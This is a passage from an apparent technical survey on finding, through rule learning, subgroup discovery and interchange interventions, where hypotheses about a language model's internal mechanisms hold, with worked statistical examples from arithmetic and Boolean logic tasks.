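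*Robust subgroup discovery* shows that the saving from adding a subgroup is equivalent to a Bayesian test of whether the subgroup differs from the whole dataset, plus a penalty for the number of possible rules. Unlike the corrections above, this penalty also discourages needless conditions.

However, a positive saving doesn't limit the chance of a false finding to 5%. If the results are pure noise with a known overall rate, the chance of saving at least k bits is at most 2^−k, by a general result in coding theory. The limit is 5% for a saving of 4.3 bits, but SSD++ accepts any saving above zero, for which the limit is 100%. The actual rate of false findings may be much lower, but this isn't guaranteed. This makes little difference to "A", which saves about 214 bits, but it matters for a subgroup that saves only one or two.

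The guarantee that SSD++ adds the best-supported subgroup also applies only to subgroups that its beam search finds. The penalty covers only choices that the encoding includes. If a researcher inspects the results, notices that H1 fails above 50 and then defines the condition "both operands are below 50", the penalty is the same as if that condition had been there from the start.

### Testing on data the search has not used

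A holdout test makes it unnecessary to count the candidate rules. In the version Webb published in 2007, the researcher divides the data in two, searches one part for rules, and tests the selected rules on the other part. The correction for multiple testing then needs to cover only the rules tested on the second part, however many the search tried.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how much this helps. For a rule with n independent covered cases, the chance that its observed precision exceeds its true precision by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With k rules, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on the true precision of

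observed precision − √(ln(k/0.05) / 2n).

Suppose a rule has an observed precision of 0.91 on 200 independent cases. If the researcher fixed this rule and one other before seeing those cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.81 on the rule's true precision. If the researcher used the same cases to choose the rule from all 161,800 rules, the bound is about 0.72. Exact binomial calculations are less cautious and give about 0.86 and 0.77, but the gap is similar.

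Holding out data is often worthwhile even though it leaves fewer cases for the test. If the rule covers 400 cases in all, using every one for both search and testing gives a Hoeffding bound of 0.77. Keeping 200 for testing two rules gives 0.81. The two approaches break even when the search has only 80 candidates. (This assumes that searching half of the data still finds the same rule, which is likely for a large region like A but less so for a small one.)

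The next table makes the same comparison for a rule that covers 100 of the 1,000 prompts, 50 of them in the held-out half. It shows how many successes the rule needs for the researcher to conclude, at the 5% level, that H1's success rate there is above its overall rate of 50%.

| How the researcher tests the rule | Prompts in the test | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, no other rules | 100 | 59 (59%) |
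| Chosen from 161,800, with Bonferroni | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| One of ten rules tested on the held-out half | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| The only rule tested on the held-out half | 50 | 32 (64%) |

Webb also requires each rule to do better than all its simpler versions, which filters out the thousands of rules that add an irrelevant condition to A. "A and B" fails this test because its small lead over prompts that satisfy A without B could easily be due to chance.

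Held-out data can test the rules only once, because if the rules fail and the researcher uses the results to revise them, that data has become part of the search. The held-out data must also be independent of the search data. If 25+31 is in one set and 31+25 is in the other, the test partly repeats the search. Interchange interventions can link the two sets less obviously, because each intervention uses two prompts. A partner prompt that makes H1 fail during the search should not appear again in the test. Fresh prompts with fresh partners are the safest choice, and for a language model, using them mainly takes computing time.

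When new data are expensive, setting half aside is a serious loss. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, present a method that uses the data more efficiently. It looks for a region where the average outcome exceeds a chosen cutoff, such as a region where H1 is right more than 80% of the time. It works by cutting pieces off a large region, as follows:

1. Start with a region that includes every possible input. Reveal the results for a random share of the cases, or use prior knowledge, to get a first idea of where the outcome is low.
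2. Use the revealed results to predict which part of the region is worst, and cut into it just far enough to reveal one more case.
3. Add that case to the revealed results, update the prediction and cut again.
4. When the remaining region looks good enough, test whether its average exceeds the cutoff, using only the cases that are still hidden inside it.
5. If the test succeeds, report the region. Otherwise, continue cutting and test again later.

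Chiseling sets a region's boundary using only cases it has already cut away, so the cases still hidden remain a random sample from the region. The researcher can therefore use any machine learning method, or a hunch, to decide where to cut without invalidating the test. Chiseling also learns from each test case it cuts away, whereas a holdout never uses its test cases to improve the region.

When regions are tested one after another, a failed test affects the next one, because it means the average inside the region wasn't very high, and the next region contains many of the same cases. Cheng and colleagues calculate this effect exactly and divide the 5% error allowance among the tests. For yes-or-no outcomes, the chance of reporting a region whose true average is at or below the cutoff is then at most 5% at any sample size, provided the cases are independent draws from the same source. For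 other outcomes, the guarantee is approximate and improves with more data.

Cheng and colleagues score results by multiplying the region's coverage by how far its average exceeds the cutoff. This is WRAcc with the cutoff in place of the overall rate. They ran simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, 100 features and a cutoff of 0.9, comparing chiseling with different forms of data splitting. With each method at its best setting, chiseling scored 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method.

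They also applied chiseling to a survey experiment with 36,501 responses, in which Americans were more likely to support spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", by about 35 percentage points on average. They searched for a region where the difference was above 45 points and found one containing about 4% of the sample, with an observed difference of 50 points.

Chiseling can produce boxes, in which each feature has a lower and an upper limit, but the rules describing them may be long. The survey data had 152 features, and Cheng and colleagues examined the ten that restricted the region most. Chiseling can't restore a piece it has cut off, and in its basic form it reports one region for one cutoff, without an estimate of the region's average. The guarantee covers only that average, so the region may still contain a part where the hypothesis usually fails.

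### Conditions that only accompany the cause

In the 1990s, a rule learner trained on records of pneumonia patients produced a rule that having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. The rule would have held on new records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who used it to send these patients home would have put them in danger.

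The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose the arithmetic prompts have two wordings, "What is 12 + 34?" and "Add 12 and 34". All 400 prompts in A use "What is", but only 20 of the others do, and H1 is right on five of those 20. The rule "if the prompt begins with 'What is', then H1 predicts the model correctly" covers 420 prompts and holds for 370 of them, or 88%. This high accuracy comes from the size of the operands, and the wording makes no difference.

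This rule would pass every check described so far. It is simple and covers many cases, chance is very unlikely to explain its success, and it would be about 88% precise on any number of new prompts from the same source. Bonferroni corrections, shuffled data, MDL penalties, holdout tests and chiseling all test whether a pattern exists in the population that supplied the data, and this one does. The interchange interventions don't reveal the problem either, because the researcher intervened on the model's internal state but only observed which wordings went with which operands.

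The researcher has to separate the wording from the operands to find the problem. One way is to intervene on the prompts by rewriting each one in the other wording, with the same numbers, and rerunning the tests. If H1 still works on "Add 12 and 34" and still fails on "What is 68 + 71?", the wording isn't responsible. The other way is to test on shifted data, in which the two properties no longer go together. If each wording appeared in half of the prompts inside A and half of those outside it, the precision of the "What is" rule would fall to 50%, the same as H1's overall rate, while the precision of "A" would stay at 91%.

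Both methods depend on the researcher thinking of the right alternative. Someone who never suspects the wording won't vary it. Rewriting a prompt may also change something else, such as its length. Some properties can't be varied independently. For example, every prompt that satisfies A also satisfies C (a sum below 100).

The researcher can still compare A and C on the ten prompts that satisfy C but not A, where H1 is right twice. If C were the true boundary and H1 were right on 91% of prompts throughout it, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten would be below one in a million. These ten prompts are strong evidence for A over C, even though the lists built on the two conditions score almost the same. Another 1,000 prompts from the same source would add only about ten more of this kind, but a researcher can write 100 of them directly.

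## What do rules fitted to a model's behaviour show about its internals?

A rule can pass every check in the previous section whatever its target is. The easiest target to collect is the model's output, because recording it only requires running the model. Most methods that explain models with rules use this target. Their rules describe which inputs lead to which outputs, but don't provide evidence about the computation in between.

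### Rules learned from inputs and outputs

The rule about "not" and "bad" in film reviews comes from Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018 to explain single predictions. An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the input and almost settle the output. While they hold, the rest of the input can change and the prediction will stay the same at least 95% of the time, or whatever threshold the user sets. For a sentence, the method works as follows:

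1. Start with an empty rule, and form every extension by one condition, such as "the word 'bad' appears".
2. For each candidate, generate altered sentences that keep the required words and randomly replace some of the others. The share that still gets the original prediction is an estimate of the rule's precision.
3. Extend the most precise candidates, as in a beam search, and spend most of the samples on candidates that are hard to rank.
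4. Once some rules exceed the threshold with high confidence, choose the one with the highest coverage.

If 196 of 200 altered sentences keep their prediction, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the rule's precision is above 95%. With 195, it would not. However, this precision is measured on altered sentences, and random replacement can produce sentences that no reviewer would write, so the rule may be more or less precise on real reviews.

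*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an earlier system with the same two aims, high precision and clear limits on coverage. Later methods mostly changed how rules handle numeric features. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) points out that Anchors needs someone to divide these features into ranges beforehand, and uses a decision tree to choose the thresholds instead. In *MAIRE* (2020), Sharma, Reddy and colleagues look for the largest box around an input in which a high share of cases get the same label. They then combine boxes from many inputs to explain more of the model's behaviour.

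Regional rule extraction starts from a kind of output instead of a single input. *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents AMORE, a method that looks for the most precise rule for one class of predictions, given a minimum number of covered cases and a maximum number of conditions. AMORE adds one feature at a time to the rule. For each feature, it starts from the range of values in which the target class is most over-represented and widens that range until it covers enough cases.

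In one test, a model flagged 13,379 of 70,000 patients as diabetic. With one condition allowed, AMORE chose a level of at least 6.643 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. That rule covers 2,736 patients with a precision of 99.3%. A decision tree chose a level above 6.349, which covers 14,501 patients with a precision of 51.5%. But AMORE's rule covers only 20% of the patients the model flagged, compared with 56% for the tree's. Both rules set a threshold on the same feature, so most of the difference is a choice between coverage and precision. Chen and colleagues favour AMORE's rule because their score subtracts the number of wrong cases from the number of right ones.

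### Rules for where a model errs or is unsure

The target can also be the model's mistakes. DivExplorer (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) lists every rule that covers at least a chosen share of the data. It calculates how far the model's error rate under each rule is from its overall rate, and divides this difference among the rule's conditions to show which contribute most.

In *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for groups on which a model is unusually sure or unsure. They use conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of possible labels. A separate calibration sample determines how inclusive the sets must be to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Harder cases get larger sets. Du and colleagues search for rules of up to two conditions that pick out groups whose average set size is furthest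 from normal. For numeric predictions, they use the width of an interval instead.

A neural network that graded wines needed 2.47 labels per wine on average. It needed only one for wines high in free sulfur dioxide with more than about 10.8% alcohol, but five for wines high in both sulphates and total sulfur dioxide. On a dataset with 100 classes, the average was 33 labels overall and about three in the most certain group.

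A small prediction set shows that the model is confident, but not that it is right. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the sets within one subgroup may miss the right label more often than the guaranteed rate. The search ranks subgroups only by their average, subject to a minimum size. The three groups of wines with the most certain predictions share the same condition on free sulfur dioxide, so they may amount to one finding.

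DiffSub, the method in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, can find where two models differ in their errors. It scores a region by multiplying its size by the difference between the two target distributions inside it, and subtracts a penalty if other features still predict the target there, because those features could be responsible for the difference. On a benchmark with known treatment effects, removing this penalty raised the error of the estimated effects from 1.73 to 3.77.

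DiffSub compared two models that predicted people's incomes and picked out people without a PhD whose capital gains were between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars. Logistic regression misclassified about 20% of this group, while gradient boosting, a more flexible method, misclassified about 3%. Two thirds of the group had high incomes, compared with a quarter of everyone in the data, so logistic regression was failing on an unusual part of the population. The paper treats such subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

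### Where the conditions come from

When data come in a table, such as records of wines or patients, the columns supply the conditions for the rules. Text has no columns, so someone has to decide which properties the conditions can use. Anchors uses the presence of words. A program can compute other properties of a prompt, such as its length or the last digit of a number in it. Chen and colleagues suggest first translating the text into semantic concepts.

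For images, Chen and colleagues used the network's own internal values as conditions. Their rule for the digit 7 requires internal value 44 to be at least 6.223 and value 114 to be between 0 and 3.105. The rule has a precision of 90%, but the researchers had to examine matching images to work out what it meant.

A language model can also generate candidate conditions. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, give a language model batches of successes and failures and ask it what might separate them. They keep a candidate only if a program can check it on every example.

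The choice of conditions limits how accurate the rules can be. Suppose the researcher in the invented arithmetic example had thought of condition B (an operand ends in 5) but not of A (both operands are below 50). The best rule list for where hypothesis H1 works would then be wrong on 44% of prompts, instead of 17%. A wider search or more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because B doesn't contain the information needed to predict where H1 works.

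### What identical outputs leave open

Two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways, just as there are different ways to add three numbers. Any rule about inputs and outputs then has the same coverage and precision for both networks, so even a perfectly accurate rule doesn't show how either one computes its outputs. If two models give different outputs, as in the income example, their computations must differ somewhere, but the rule doesn't show where.

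A model may not rely on the conditions in a rule fitted to its behaviour, even when those conditions suggest a mechanism. One of AMORE's rules for a model that predicts sepsis requires at least 34 hourly heart-rate readings by the 45th hour in intensive care, and at least 34 temperature readings by the 38th. Chen and colleagues infer that the model relies on how often staff take measurements. It may, but frequent measurement probably accompanies other signs of illness that the model could be using instead.

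Rules can describe a model's internal values as well as its inputs. In *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025) search for pairs of rules, one about neurons and one about inputs, that cover nearly the same cases. In a network that predicts the severity of dementia, they paired a rule about the activity of three neurons with a rule about five cognitive and biological measures. At least one of the rules held for 16 patients, and both held for 12 of them.

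This pairing comes closer to describing the model's mechanism, but it still shows only what occurs together. The three neurons could be active for these patients without affecting the prediction. A researcher has to change the neurons' values and check whether the prediction changes.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Interventions on real language models suggest that their arithmetic doesn't follow one procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of the model's internal state with values from other prompts to find which parts affect the answer. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry the operands and the operator to the final position. The later multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process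 one position at a time, then compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLPs were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can describe. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns by inspection, then counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the prompts that most activated it overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the pattern. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one pattern.

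In effect, each neuron has its own rule. The prompt "226 − 68 =" satisfies several of these rules, and each matching neuron adds a little to the score of 158, which together make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It is closer to CN2's unordered rules, where every rule that applies contributes to the result, than to a decision list, where only one rule determines it. This makes it harder to divide inputs into regions with one explanation each, because the neurons' regions overlap and a single heuristic rarely determines the answer.

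Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence than matching their patterns. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

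In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of heuristics, and a rule based only on which patterns a prompt fits would not capture this difference in support. The findings may not extend to models that process numbers one digit at a time, since all four models studied process whole numbers as single units.

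### Learning a rule for each neuron

Sovrano and colleagues' method, MechaRule, learns the patterns from data instead of relying on a list made by hand. They tested it on the four arithmetic operations, with operands up to 299. Their "neurons" are the individual values that an MLP adds to the model's internal state, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied units inside the MLP. MechaRule has four stages:

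1. Record whether the model answers each prompt correctly, and learn rules that separate success from failure. Conditions include "the first operand is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200".
2. Use each of the best rules to split the prompts into those it covers and those it doesn't. Choose a small, varied sample from each side, and use a quick gradient-based estimate to shortlist neurons.
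3. Replace a whole group of neurons with their average values, which is a form of ablation, and count how many answers change between right and wrong. Discard the group if the upper confidence limit for this share is below 20% on both sides of the split. Otherwise, halve the group and test each half, until only single neurons remain.
4. For each remaining neuron, record which answers change when that neuron alone is replaced, and learn a rule that predicts those changes.

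The rules from MechaRule's first stage describe only the model's outputs. Those from the last stage also describe its internals, by identifying the inputs for which a particular neuron affects whether the model answers correctly. They don't describe what the neuron computes. MechaRule records only whether the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the model gives the specific new answer that a hypothesis predicts.

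Sovrano and colleagues judge the final rules by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses. A rule that always predicts the more common result can have high accuracy, but it can't have a high MCC. They count a rule as good if its MCC is at least 0.70 on held-out prompts. In the invented example, the rule "if A, then H1 predicts the model correctly" has an MCC of 0.67, so it would fail.

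| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Influential neurons found | Good held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

For every prompt that a model answered correctly, replacing at least one of the neurons found made the answer wrong. A single neuron can produce most of this result, so it doesn't show that the neurons found fully explain the model's arithmetic. In Qwen2-7B, replacing one neuron in layer 4 cut accuracy on a sample of correctly answered prompts to 3% on one side of the split and 0% on the other. Such a neuron is necessary for the model's arithmetic, but it isn't a heuristic for particular operands.

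The opposite result needs similar caution. In Qwen2-7B, 72.8% of wrong answers became right when at least one of the 135 neurons was disabled. But each wrong answer had 135 chances to become right. If disabling each neuron had an independent 1% chance of correcting a given answer, 74% of wrong answers would become right at least once.

The held-out scores are also surprisingly high, since overfitting usually lowers scores on held-out data. For arithmetic on Qwen2-7B, 114 rules reached an MCC of 0.70 on held-out prompts, but only 41 did when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the prompts. The held-out prompts may have been easier to predict, or too few to give stable scores.

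### How much the learned splits contribute

MechaRule assumes that rules describing when a model succeeds or fails help to locate the neurons responsible. Sovrano and colleagues tested this by changing how they split the prompts in the second stage. The totals below combine results from arithmetic and a second task, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

| How the prompts were split | Neurons with a rule | MCC at least 0.70 | MCC at least 0.85 |
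|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 1,486 | 399 (27%) | 58 |
| Similarity of the model's representations, no rules | 1,211 | 342 (28%) | 54 |
| Learned rules, but randomly sampled prompts | 1,170 | 258 (22%) | 41 |
| Rules learned from shuffled labels | 242 | 124 (51%) | 29 |

The shuffling affected only the split. The later stages still measured each neuron's real effects and learned rules from those measurements, so the 124 is not the number of good rules that chance alone produces. It does show that a meaningless split is enough to find many neurons whose effects follow a describable pattern, perhaps because the strongest neurons show up on almost any sample. Estimating how many of the final rules are due to chance would require shuffling each neuron's recorded effects before the last stage.

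Learned splits led to more neurons, but only about 27% of the rules for those neurons reached the cutoff for a good rule, compared with 51% of the rules from shuffled splits. The advantage of learned splits over splits based only on the model's representations was small, at 57 rules, or 17%. Choosing varied prompts made a bigger difference, since random sampling lost 141 good rules. The evidence that rules about behaviour point towards the right internals is therefore weak. Most of MechaRule's success comes from measuring the neurons' effects directly.

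The group search is also much better at finding neurons whose replacement spoils correct answers than neurons whose replacement repairs wrong ones. Sovrano and colleagues checked the search on one of the splits by testing every shortlisted neuron individually. In Qwen2-7B, the search had found 120 of the 160 neurons whose replacement spoiled at least 20% of the correct answers on one side of the split, including all 48 that spoiled at least half. It needed only 2% as many tests as the individual check. But it had found only 11 of the 168 neurons whose replacement repaired at least 20% of the wrong answers on one side.

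This is probably because repairing an answer requires the rest of the model to keep working. Replacing one harmful neuron may correct an error, but replacing hundreds at once also replaces neurons needed for the right answer. The group then appears to have no effect, so the search discards all of it, including the harmful neuron. The paper's main figure, that the search finds 97% of the most influential neurons, covers only neurons that change at least half of the answers, and most of those neurons spoil correct answers. The search found 66% of all the neurons in these comparisons.

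Sovrano and colleagues chose not to correct their confidence levels for the number of groups tested. With a full correction, the confidence limits were so wide that the search could discard few groups. Omitting the correction mainly causes this search to miss neurons, rather than produce false findings as it would in most searches, because an error in one of these tests discards a group that should have stayed. Reaching a single neuron in Qwen2-7B takes about 12 halvings, so a neuron with a borderline effect has many chances to be discarded by mistake.

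False findings are more likely at the end of the search, because the search then keeps any neuron whose effect could plausibly reach 20%. It kept one neuron because the upper limit for its effect was 21%, although replacing that neuron had changed only 11% of answers on one side of the split and 2% on the other.

The results also depend on what replaces a neuron's value. Sovrano and colleagues normally used the neuron's average value at that position in the answer. When they instead used the observed value closest to the neuron's overall average, the number of neurons with a rule in Qwen2-7B's arithmetic fell from 135 to 50. Some of the original 135 may therefore have mattered only because the replacement put the model into an unusual state.

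## How can inputs be assigned to competing mechanistic hypotheses?

MechaRule's ablations can't show which of several hypotheses about intermediate steps fits which inputs. That requires interchange interventions, which provide evidence about pairs of inputs, although each input must be assigned to a hypothesis individually. Pîslar and colleagues, who study a network that adds three numbers, make these assignments with a greedy algorithm that is sequential covering without the rules.

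### Sets of inputs with no failures

Their method grew out of a stricter one in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020). That paper studied BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. BERT had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the implication runs the other way. The hypothesis was that BERT first works out how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

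The dataset had 2,678 examples. At one promising location in the network, the researchers ran a swap for every ordered pair of examples, about seven million swaps. They built a graph in which each example is a node, and two examples are linked if the swaps in both directions give the predicted result. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is linked, so the hypothesis correctly predicts every swap within a clique.

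No known method finds the largest clique efficiently in every case, so a greedy search removed poorly connected examples until only a clique remained. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9% of the data. If each link had depended on a coin toss, even one clique of more than 20 examples would have been extremely unlikely. The examples in the largest clique contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "flowers"), so they were not a random sample.

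If the two words are related in the same way in every example of a clique, the hypothesis predicts that no swap will change the answer, so a location that has no effect on BERT's answer would pass every test. The 2020 study therefore accepted only cliques that contained both relations. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the same method to 1,000 examples from a harder dataset and required each clique to include at least one swap predicted to change the answer.

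The weakness of cliques is that a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique. Suppose a hypothesis fails on a random 1% of swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 99%. About 98% of pairs are then linked, because the swap must succeed in both directions. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest clique would contain at most about 230, so a nearly perfect hypothesis would appear to explain less than a quarter of them.

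### Learning where a quantity sits

Before running any swaps, the researcher has to guess where the network encodes a quantity. There are too many groups of neurons to test them all, and the quantity may be spread over neurons that also encode other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the location.

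Their illustration is a tiny network that answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold mixtures of the inputs:

neuron 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

neuron 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The answer is "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we hypothesize that neuron 1 holds the first input. On the inputs 0 and 1, the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing neuron 1's value with 0.60, its value on the inputs 1 and 1, should make the answer "true", since both inputs would count as 1. But the total is 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

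The hypothesis fails because the network stores the first input along a slanted direction, not in one neuron. Treating the two neuron values as a point on a plane and rotating the plane by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are the two inputs. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it as follows:

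1. Choose a layer and a number of coordinates to swap, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's values.
2. Take two inputs, rotate the internal values for both, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotate back and let the network finish.
3. Compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjust the rotation slightly to make the predicted answer more likely.
4. Repeat with many pairs. The network itself never changes.

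A perfect score does not always mean the network has computed the quantity. In a language task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a location with an IIA of 100% for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the location held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could still compute the relation.

### Combining hypotheses

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers X, Y and Z perfectly. They then used DAS to test seven hypotheses at every layer. Under three of the hypotheses, one of the numbers is still separate. Under another three, the network has added a particular pair, and under the last, it has added all three numbers.

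DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the full sum was partly right. Among the pairs, X+Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can combine X with Y before it reaches Z. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a middle layer holds different quantities for different prompts.

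The competing hypotheses in this experiment may therefore be stages of one procedure. The network may add in the same order on every prompt but, at a given layer, have already computed X+Y on some prompts while X is still separate on others. To find out whether the network uses different methods of addition, a researcher would have to compare the assignments at several layers.

A combined causal model joins several hypotheses by dividing the inputs among them. The paper's illustration uses the size of X:

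- If X is at most 3, the network adds X and Y first.
- If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y and Z first.
- If X is above 6, it adds all three numbers at once.

Each hypothesis has its own intermediate variable. On each prompt, only the variable of the hypothesis assigned to that prompt has a value.

Adding all three at once is the trivial model mentioned earlier, which is always right. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial hypothesis, which is the same as coverage. In the illustration, 600 of the 1,000 prompts have an X of 6 or less, so the strength is 60%. Assigning every prompt to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every prompt to one specific hypothesis gives full strength and that hypothesis's IIA. Strength doesn't depend on how much a hypothesis claims, so "X is still separate"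 counts as much as "the network has already added X and Y".

### Dividing the inputs greedily

The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, and the algorithm tries to assign as many inputs as possible to non-trivial hypotheses while keeping IIA at or above that minimum. The algorithm reuses the alignments that DAS learned for each hypothesis separately.

1. For each hypothesis, draw a graph with one node per input. Run the swaps in both directions for every pair of inputs. The edge between them has a weight of 1 if both results match the hypothesis, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a set of inputs is the average weight over all its pairs.
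2. For each hypothesis, sort the unassigned inputs from the best connected to the worst. Go down the list and add each input to a set if the set's IIA stays at or above the minimum. Otherwise skip it.
3. Compare the sets, and assign the largest one to its hypothesis.
4. Remove those inputs, and repeat from step 2 on the rest until no hypothesis can take any more. Whatever remains goes to the trivial model.

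These steps follow the paper's pseudocode. The procedure described in the main text stops at the first input that fails instead of skipping it, which can only make the sets smaller. With 1,000 inputs, step 1 requires 999,000 swaps per hypothesis.

The paper works through an example with eight inputs, two hypotheses (i and j) and a minimum IIA of 0.4. Eight inputs form 28 pairs. The edges for hypothesis j have a total weight of 8, so its IIA over all inputs is 8/28, or 0.29, which is below the minimum. Its inputs, from best connected to worst, are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8 and 6.

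The algorithm adds inputs 1, 7, 4 and 5 to the set. Adding input 3 would bring the average below 0.4, so the algorithm skips it and adds input 2. These five inputs form ten pairs with a total weight of 4.5, which gives an IIA of 0.45. A sixth input would add five pairs, and the resulting 15 pairs would need a total weight of at least 6 to keep the average at 0.4 or above. Neither input 8 nor input 6 would add the required 1.5, so the algorithm stops at five inputs.

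That leaves inputs 3, 8 and 6 for hypothesis i, but its graph has no edges among them. Each would pass on its own, though only because a single input has no pairs to test, so all three go to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 5/8, or 62.5%, at an IIA of 0.45. (The example starts with j because j has the higher overall IIA. The pseudocode would build a set for both hypotheses and keep the larger.)

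Set beside the rule learner CN2, the algorithm has the same loop.

| Step | CN2 | Pîslar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Build candidates | Add conditions to rules | Add inputs to each hypothesis's set |
| Choose one | Best score among rules that pass a significance test | Largest set that meets the minimum IIA |
| Remove | The cases the rule covers | The inputs in the set |
| Stop | No rule passes the test | No hypothesis can take more inputs |
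| Leftovers | Default rule | Trivial model |

This algorithm maximises coverage subject to a minimum IIA, which is one of the three ways to pick a point on a coverage–accuracy frontier, with IIA in place of precision. Unlike CN2, which can add only cases that share a condition, it can put any two inputs in the same set. Whether an input fits a set also depends on the other inputs in it, because the same input may swap well with one set and badly with another.

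### Results on addition and logic

For addition, Pîslar and colleagues divided the prompts at layer 7, using minimum IIAs of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At minimums of 0.9 and above, combinations such as "Z is separate" with Y+Z, or "Z is separate" with X+Z, covered more prompts than any of their members did alone. The combination of all the hypotheses covered the most. At 0.8, the single hypotheses covered as many prompts as the combinations.

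The other task was Boolean logic. Each prompt applies "and" or "or" to two truth values, X and Y. Each value may have a "not" in front of it, and so may the whole expression, which gives 64 possible prompts. The network could evaluate the expression from the inside out, or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inwards, turning "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". Each intermediate value in either method gives one hypothesis. The researchers chose layer 10 because the hypotheses' scores began to separate there.

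| Hypotheses at layer 10 | Share of prompts covered at 100% IIA |
|---|---|
| X, X's operator, or X after its operator, each alone | 50% or less |
| X after its operator, combined with X or with its operator | 75% |
| X's operator combined with X after both operators (De Morgan) | 88% |

"Operator" here means "not" or its absence. At a minimum IIA of 0.8, each hypothesis covered all 64 prompts by itself, so combining hypotheses could not increase coverage.

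Some of the gain follows from the algorithm's design, which guarantees that a combination of hypotheses covers at least as much as its best member. The first round keeps the largest set of inputs that any single hypothesis can cover, and later rounds only add to it. The informative result is therefore how much more the combination covers.

In the logic task, even the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Swapping X changes the predicted answer only if the two prompts have different values of X and the rest of the expression leaves the result dependent on X. If the other side of an "and" is false, for example, the "and" is false whatever X is. Both conditions hold for only about a quarter of swaps, so a location with no effect on the answer would still reach an IIA of about 0.75, not far below the lowest minimum of 0.8.

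An ineffective location would also do well at 100%. In 32 of the 64 prompts, X can't affect the answer, so the hypothesis predicts no change for any swap among them. The ineffective location passes all of these tests and covers 50% of the prompts. In 16 of the other 32, X is true after its operator. A second hypothesis about that value predicts no change for any swap among those 16, which brings the total to 75%. These percentages match the paper's figures of at most 50% for one hypothesis and 75% for two.

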